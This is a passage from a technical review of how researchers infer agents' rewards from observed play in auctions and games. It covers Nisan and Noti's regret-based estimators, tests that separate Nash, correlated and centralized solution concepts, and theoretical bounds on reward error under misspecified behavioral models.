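The methods did much better for participants with high values. Under VCG, both methods were off by about 13% for participants with the highest value and about 40% for those with the lowest. Across both auction types, participants with the highest value earned less than 6% below what they could have with the best fixed bid, while those with the lowest value fell more than 50% short of it.

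Nisan and Noti found that the participants with low values bid too high. Bidding optimally would have kept these participants in the worst positions, and Nisan and Noti suspect that they found this frustrating and tried to win anyway. The experimenters had assigned the values at random, so a difference in skill or education between the groups cannot explain the result. Under GSP, the regret method overestimated the lowest value by 37% on average, because high bids make sense only for someone who values clicks more.

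This error is systematic, so data from more auctions would not remove it. Dividing the estimates by the average bias for each participant's usual position greatly reduced the errors. But Nisan and Noti calculated the biases from the true values, which a researcher normally wouldn't have.

### Using the whole regret curve

A follow-up paper, *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (Nisan and Noti, 2017), estimates a bidder's value by averaging over all possible values, weighting each by exp(−λ · regret), instead of choosing the single value with the lowest regret. With a high λ, the estimate approaches the lowest-regret value, while with a λ near zero it approaches the middle of the range that the researcher considers possible.

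One of their examples is a game with a hidden payoff x, which the row player gets when the players choose Up and Left. For the row player, Up pays 0 against Right, and Down pays 9 against Left and 10 against Right. In the recorded session, the column player chose Left 68% of the time. For Up and Down to be equally good, as in a mixed Nash equilibrium,

0.68x = 0.68 · 9 + 0.32 · 10, so x ≈ 13.7.

The true payoff was 10. Regret is lowest at x = 13.7, but a lower estimate is reasonable because the row player mostly chose Down, so regret increases by 0.61 per point above 13.7 and by only 0.07 per point below it. Averaging over whole numbers from 0 to 100 with λ = 3 gives an estimate of 10.2. Allowing negative payoffs as well would lower it to about 9.4.

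The 2017 paper tests all the methods on the ad auctions and on 108 sessions of human play in 12 games with two actions per player. In these small games, each method estimated one payoff at a time, given the other seven. The table gives root mean squared errors, in payoff points for the small games and coins for the auctions.

| Method | Two-action games | VCG auctions | GSP auctions |
|---|---|---|---|
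| Equilibrium | 3.41 | 6.46 | 9.73 and 9.87 |
| Lowest regret | 3.25 | 6.26 | 8.02 |
| Weighted by regret | 2.29 | 4.22 | 5.09 |
| Guessing 33 coins | – | 8.49 | 8.49 |

In the two-action games, replacing Nash equilibrium with low regret makes no real difference. Nisan and Noti explain that both methods give the same estimate in such games if x can be any number. The regret method has a slightly lower error only because they restricted it to whole numbers, which usually rounded the estimate in the right direction.

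The large improvement comes from the weighting. The weights allow for mistakes, as noisy best response does, and averaging also pulls uncertain estimates toward the middle of the range. In the ad auctions, this corrects some of the bias for participants with low values, because their regret rises slowly as the assumed value falls. Nisan and Noti found an improvement for a wide range of λ. But they did not average over values in the same way under an equilibrium model, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from averaging alone.

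Allowing for noise therefore helped in these experiments but hurt in Bajari and Hortaçsu's. The two methods apply noise differently. The logit model assigns a probability to each bid, and it fails when many bids are worth about the same. The weighted-regret method assumes only that a whole sequence of play is less likely if its total regret is high.

### From one value to a whole reward function

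Reward inference is unusually easy in auctions because the researcher has to infer only one number per bidder, and the rules determine the rest of the reward. In a general Markov game, the observed behavior may provide no information about most of the reward's entries. The two-action games are closer to that general case, but even there the researcher knew every payoff except one.

Estimating risk aversion as well as value already caused problems. A bid of $19.20 fits a value of $28.80 without risk aversion or $24 with it, and estimating both unknowns from real bids produced impossible values of θ. So even if a solution concept gives accurate estimates of a bidder's value, it would not necessarily recover a complete payoff table.

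The human biases are more likely to carry over to richer games. Participants bid too high when they had little chance of winning, so the inferrers overestimated their values. In other games, people who keep trying to win when they have little chance could mislead an inferrer in the same way. If more rewards were unknown, the inferrer could also explain this behavior in more ways, and the error could appear in any of the inferred rewards.

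## When the data can reveal a wrong solution concept

In the auction experiments, researchers could check each inferred value against the one the experimenter had assigned. Without assigned values, they can test a solution concept only against the behavior itself. Behavior can sometimes rule out a solution concept if the possible rewards are limited or the data are varied. Lin and colleagues think that whoever infers the rewards must already know the solution concept, because the players' actions do not reveal it. They are right about a single game in which the agents choose independently and their rewards could be anything.

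### One game and unrestricted rewards

Suppose two agents play a one-shot game, choose independently, and use each of their actions at least some of the time. A researcher who knows none of the payoffs can make any of the four main solution concepts fit perfectly:

- For noisy best response at precision 1, let action aᵢ pay agent i the amount ln πᵢ(aᵢ), whatever the other agent does. The logit formula then gives back πᵢ.
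- For Nash or correlated equilibrium, let each agent's payoff depend only on the other agent's action. All its own actions are then equally good.
- For centralized control, let one agent's payoffs be the negative of the other's. The total is then always zero.

These games are implausible, but no number of further encounters of the same kind would contradict them.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) describes the same situation for a single agent. Let g be the rule the agent actually uses to turn its reward into a policy, and f the rule the researcher assumes. If the true reward is R*, the researcher observes g(R*) and infers a reward R for which f(R) = g(R*). The paper's definition of robustness requires that such a reward always exists, so the researcher never observes behavior that f rules out, and the data cannot reveal this kind of misspecification.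 To reject f, a researcher needs behavior that no permitted reward could produce under f.

In a later paper, Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that choosing the simplest explanation is not enough to identify both the reward and the behavioral model from one data set.

### Correlated actions

Correlation between agents' actions can rule out a solution concept even when the rewards are unrestricted. If the joint action frequencies in some state differ from the products of the agents' individual action frequencies by more than sampling error, no single Nash or quantal response equilibrium can explain them.

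The Chicken drivers who took turns would fail this test within a few encounters, but weaker coordination takes far more data to detect. Suppose two drivers each go straight half the time and follow a shared signal in one encounter out of ten. They choose opposite actions 55% of the time instead of 50%. A researcher would need about 780 encounters for an 80% chance of finding this difference at the usual 5% significance level.

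Correlation alone does not identify the right concept. The agents may follow a signal, obey a controller, or switch between several Nash equilibria. They may also react independently to something the researcher didn't record. Suppose each driver goes straight 40% of the time on dry days and 10% on wet days. Over equal numbers of dry and wet days, each goes straight 25% of the time. If their choices were uncorrelated, they would crash in 6.25% of encounters, but they crash in 8.5%, although they never coordinate. *Sharp Test for Equilibrium Uniqueness in Discrete Games with Private Information* addresses the related problem of telling whether data come from one equilibrium or several. Its test requires an observable variable that stands in for the unrecorded circumstances.

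Finding no correlation between the agents' actions rules out even less. Any deterministic joint policy passes a test for independence, even one chosen by a central controller. Independent play is also consistent with Nash equilibrium, correlated equilibrium and quantal response.

### Restricted rewards

A researcher who limits the possible rewards also limits the behavior that each concept can explain. Suppose an agent picks an effort level e of 0, 1, 2 or 3. Given how the others play, effort e is worth θe − e² to the agent, where θ is unknown. At most two neighboring levels can tie for best, so an agent who regularly uses three or more levels is not playing an exact equilibrium.

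Noisy best response allows all four levels but restricts their frequencies. The log odds of choosing 1 over 0, 2 over 1 and 3 over 2 must be λ(θ − 1), λ(θ − 3) and λ(θ − 5), so each is 2λ lower than the one before. An agent who chooses levels 0 and 3 with probability 0.4 each and levels 1 and 2 with probability 0.1 each violates this at any positive precision λ, because its log odds rise.

The researcher still can't tell whether the solution concept or the reward formula is wrong. For example, the agent's reward might drop by a fixed amount whenever it does any work, which θe − e² leaves out. The test is most informative when the researcher knows the rewards completely, as Khan and Fridovich-Keil did when they inferred which of two agents was the leader.

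### Changed payoffs and dynamics

Another approach is to change the game in a known way and require the same unknown rewards to explain the behavior before and after. A well-chosen change affects one solution concept's predictions but not another's.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, both players always cooperated, and the researcher knew every payoff except T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. Their cooperation was consistent with any T up to 6 under centralized control and any T up to 3 under Nash equilibrium. The researcher could test these two assumptions by adding a rule that a player who defects alone also takes k points from the other player. The rule leaves the total payoff for every pair of actions the same, so a central controller has no reason to change anything. In a Nash equilibrium between self-interested players, both keep cooperating only if T + k ≤ 3. If the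 researcher knows that T isn't negative and sets k to 4, continued cooperation would rule out self-interested Nash play, while a switch to defection by both players would rule out centralized control.

This test cannot distinguish a controller from two players who each care about the other as much as about themselves, because it makes no difference to them either who ends up with the k points. The test also requires that the players understand the new rule and have had time to adjust to it. In games with several equilibria, a switch from one to another could look like a change in the rewards.

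When the dynamics change, a failed prediction is not enough to reject a solution concept, because the inferred reward may be wrong even if the concept is right. The researcher has to show that no reward fits both the old and the new behavior. Skalse and Abate prove that, for the standard single-agent models, even a correct model cannot guarantee a reward that has the right optimal policies under every change to the dynamics. Suppose an action leads to one of two cells with equal probability. A reward of 1 for landing in the first cell and 0 for the second fits the agent's behavior as well as the reverse, because the average is 0.5 either way. If the first cell's probability rises to 90%, the action is worth 0.9 under the first reward and 0.1 under the second.

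### New partners

A researcher can also replace one agent with partners whose policies are known. In Chicken, if the partner goes straight with probability q, a noisily responding agent's log odds of going straight are λ(1 + qc), where λ is the agent's precision and c is the crash payoff. Responses to two partners with different values of q determine λ and c. Responses to a third provide a test of the model, because the three log odds must lie on a straight line when plotted against q. With the true crash payoff of −10 and a precision of 1, the agent should go straight 73% of the time against a partner who never does, 50% against one who does 10% of the time, and 27% against one who does 20% of the time.

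The straight line doesn't show whose payoffs the agent is maximizing, because an agent that also values its partner's payoff, or is told to maximize the total, produces a straight line too, with different coefficients. The test also fails if the agent doesn't know how its partner plays. For example, a trained policy that no longer learns will treat every partner alike unless it can observe the differences.

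New partners may also lead play into states that never occurred in the demonstrations. In *Matching Multiple Experts*, Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) study agents that imitate a Nash equilibrium and measure their regret, meaning how much one of them could gain by deviating. If the demonstrations cover every state, the agents recover the equilibrium exactly by matching how often each combination of state and actions occurs. If some states are missing, a perfect match can still leave regret on the order of 1/(1 − γ), which is about as bad as possible, because a deviating agent can steer play into a state where the others had nothing to copy.

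Rarely visited states cause a similar problem. In another of their examples, agent 2 behaves completely differently from the demonstrations in one state, but the agents reach that state so rarely that the average imitation error stays below any chosen limit. Agent 1's best response still changes in every state.

Bergerault and colleagues obtain a useful bound when each agent's demonstrated policy is the best one whatever the others do. With two agents, γ = 0.9 and an imitation error of 0.01, regret is at most 4 out of a possible 20. But if those policies are strictly best, observing the agents with new partners cannot help a researcher choose between Nash and correlated equilibrium, because the agents play the same way with everyone.

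### How errors in the model become errors in the reward

An undetected wrong model may do little harm or a great deal, and most of what is known about this concerns single agents. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) estimate reward parameters θ by maximum likelihood and measure the human model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the policy the model assumes.

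Their first result is pessimistic. For any data set from an environment with continuous actions, they construct a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model, yet the squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the probabilities of exactly those actions that appear in the data, so Hong and colleagues consider it unlikely in practice. Under stronger assumptions, they prove that

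average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · average divergence,

where the divergence is taken at the true reward, and c is a lower limit on how sharply the log probabilities of actions curve as θ changes.

The bound can be tight or almost useless, depending on c. For example, suppose an agent with a precision of 1 chooses between two actions, and the first has an unknown advantage θ. If the agent chooses the first action with probability p, the curvature is p(1 − p). When θ must be close to 0, c is about 0.25, and a divergence of 0.01 limits the average squared error to 0.08. When θ can be large enough for p to reach 99%, c falls to about 0.01 and the limit rises to 2.

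Hong and colleagues also ran experiments in grid worlds and the game Lunar Lander. In the grid worlds, 30% of moves went astray, and the simulated demonstrators either underestimated this risk or were too short-sighted. For Lunar Lander, the researchers trained a policy to imitate ten people, then gave the inferrer various mixtures of this policy and near-optimal play as its model of the players. The more closely the model resembled the people, the smaller the reward error. The researchers show the results only as plots, and in each case the inferrer had to find just one number, either the reward at the goal or the position of the landing pad.

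*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared an inferrer given the demonstrator's type of irrationality with one that always assumed noisy rationality. On random decision problems and a simulated driving task, using the wrong model harmed reward inference much more than the irrationality itself did. This is part of a crossed comparison for single agents, since the correct and incorrect inferrers received the same demonstrations.

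Skalse and Abate's theory is less reassuring. Inference with the single-agent logit model recovers the correct optimal policies for any demonstrator that tries every action and takes the best ones most often. It recovers the correct ranking of all policies only if the precision parameter is the only part of the model that is wrong. Inference that assumes exact optimality is not robust to any error in the behavioral model.

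Skalse and Abate also prove that, for any continuous behavioral model, an arbitrarily small change in the policy can produce a reward almost as far from the true one as their scale allows. This can happen when preferences are very weak. At a precision of 1, an agent who prefers an action by 0.01 chooses it 50.25% of the time, and an agent with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. A tiny error in the observed frequencies can therefore reverse the inferred preference.

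These findings are compatible because Hong and colleagues bound the average error when the data identify a unique θ and the log probabilities curve enough, whereas Skalse and Abate look for the worst case among nearly all rewards. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues don't establish when the curvature condition should hold, and that a small numerical error can still reverse an agent's preferences. They also acknowledge that restricting the rewards can remove some of the worst cases. For example, if only one transition earns a reward, a wrong discount factor no longer changes which policies are optimal.

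Neither theory covers games directly, but part of Skalse and Abate's applies when a researcher infers one agent's reward while holding the other agents' policies fixed at their estimates. If the other agents influence how the state changes, any error in their estimated policies is also an error in the dynamics assumed for the first agent. Skalse and Abate prove that arbitrarily small errors in the dynamics can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, at least if rewards may depend on the next state.

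Replacing one solution concept with another is harder to analyze, and it is rarely a small error. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, a central controller always makes both players cooperate, whereas noisy, self-interested players with a precision of 1 cooperate about 23% of the time. Because these policies diverge so much, a bound proportional to the divergence is loose. Both theories also assume that each reward leads to one policy, so a game with several equilibria needs a selection rule before either theory applies. Even then, a small change in the payoffs could change the selected equilibrium abruptly, which would violate the curvature condition.

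### Planning with the wrong game

Losses in play are also poor evidence against a solution concept, because small errors in the payoffs can cause them too. Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Game-to-Real Gap*, study players who each compute a Nash equilibrium of the game they believe they are in and play their own part of it. The gap is a player's actual cost minus the cost it expected. In the simplest version of their model, player i chooses a number uᵢ and has the cost

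½uᵢ² − uᵢ(ρuⱼ + εᵢ),

where ρ measures how strongly the players' choices reinforce each other and εᵢ is an outside influence on player i.

Suppose player 1 believes that both outside influences are 1, but player 2 knows that its own is 0.9. With ρ = 0.5, player 1's cost is 0.13 higher than expected. With ρ = 0.99, player 1 chooses u₁ = 100 and expects player 2 to choose 100 too, but player 2 chooses 95, and player 1's cost is almost 500 higher than expected. Ferguson and colleagues prove that, across games of this kind, the gap between actual and expected cost can be arbitrarily large however close the players' beliefs are required to be, unless the beliefs agree exactly. All players in their analysis use Nash equilibrium, so these losses come entirely from wrong beliefs about the payoffs.

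### Reporting a range of payoffs

If the data can't show which solution concept is right, a researcher can make a weaker assumption and report every payoff that fits. *The Identification Power of Equilibrium in Simple Games* (Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer, 2008) replaces Nash equilibrium with rationalizability, which requires each player to choose a best response to some belief about the others. That belief must be consistent with the others being rational, but it need not be correct. The paper examines what can be learned about the payoffs at different levels of this reasoning.

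A small market-entry game shows how much this can reduce precision. Firm A earns 5 if it enters a market alone, and firm B earns 2. If both enter, each earns d less, and a firm that stays out earns 0. The researcher wants to infer d, which is at least 0.

| Assumption | Both firms always enter | Only A ever enters |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm is rational | any d | d ≥ 2 |
| Each also knows that the other is rational | d ≤ 2 or d ≥ 5 | d ≥ 2 |
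| Nash equilibrium | d ≤ 2 | d ≥ 2 |

If both firms enter, assuming only that they are rational does not narrow the possible values of d, because each might have expected to enter alone. Assuming that B also knows A is rational rules out values between 2 and 5. At those values, A would enter whatever B did, so B would expect competition and stay out. But if only A enters, d can be inferred just as precisely without assuming Nash equilibrium.

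Changing the payoffs can recover some of the lost precision. If A receives a subsidy so large that it would enter at any plausible d, B has to expect competition. If B still enters, the researcher can conclude that d is at most 2 without assuming Nash equilibrium. In *Comment*, Aguirregabiria uses a related idea for a two-period game of market entry and exit, under conditions that include a variable with a wide range of values.

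The choice of weaker assumption matters. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study inferrers that are wrong about which options a person had. In one example, a shopper cannot judge a cheaper product on its merits, and the inferrer wrongly concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging. They find that some of these errors do less harm than others and suggest erring in the less harmful direction.

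For exact equilibria, assuming correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium is safer than assuming Nash, because the weaker concept never excludes a reward that the stronger one allows. But weakening the equilibrium concept may still exclude the true rewards when players pursue a common goal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, defecting is better whatever the other player does, so if two players cooperate under a central controller, even assuming only that each player is rational rules out their true payoffs. A range of inferred payoffs that covers this possibility has to include those that fit centralized control.

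A researcher can also allow small departures from equilibrium. Barbara and colleagues consider payoffs under which no player could gain more than α by deviating. They can then learn the set of payoffs from samples even without a minimum probability for each action, but a smaller α requires more data. The allowance is much looser for rare actions than for common ones, because an action that a player uses with probability x can be worse than the best one by up to α/x. With α = 0.01, that is 0.02 for an action used half of the time, but 1 for an action used 1% of the time.

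### Designing a full crossed comparison

The experiments by Lin, Aguirre Salazar, Chen and their colleagues each cover part of a crossed comparison, but none covers all of it.

A full version would take one set of games with known true rewards and generate demonstrations from each game under every solution concept. The games should include the Prisoner's Dilemma, where individual and group interests conflict, and Chicken, where signals and equilibrium selection matter. A zero-sum game would be a control, since methods that assume Nash or correlated equilibrium should do equally well there, all else being equal.

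The usual four concepts also mix two questions, who decides and how precisely they choose. A cleaner grid would separate these by combining three ways of deciding (one controller, independent agents, and agents with a shared signal) with exact and noisy choice. This gives six kinds of demonstrations and six inferrers, or 36 cells per game.

Every inferrer should receive the same joint records, reward class, limits on payoffs and prior, and use the same optimizer. The prior must not be centered on the true rewards, so the researcher should repeat the comparison with several randomly chosen priors. The researcher also has to keep the equilibrium selection rule fixed when generating the demonstrations and when solving the inferred games.

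In each cell, the researcher would measure:

- how well the inferrer predicts encounters it has not seen, and whether any reward fits the data to within sampling error;
- the full range of rewards that fit, and the error of the single reward that the prior selects;
- regret under the true rewards, once with policies from the inferrer's own solution concept and once with policies from the true one;
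- the accuracy of predictions after changes to the payoffs, the dynamics and the partners.

To isolate the effect of the solution concept, the researcher must compare errors across both inferrers and both data sets. Suppose a Nash inferrer has an error of 0.10 on Nash data and 0.12 on centrally controlled data, while a centralized inferrer has errors of 0.30 and 0.20. The Nash inferrer has the lower error on both data sets, even where its assumption is wrong, perhaps because its constraints work better with the prior. The average error is 0.15 when the inferrer's concept matches the data and 0.21 when it doesn't, so the wrong concept adds 0.06 on average.
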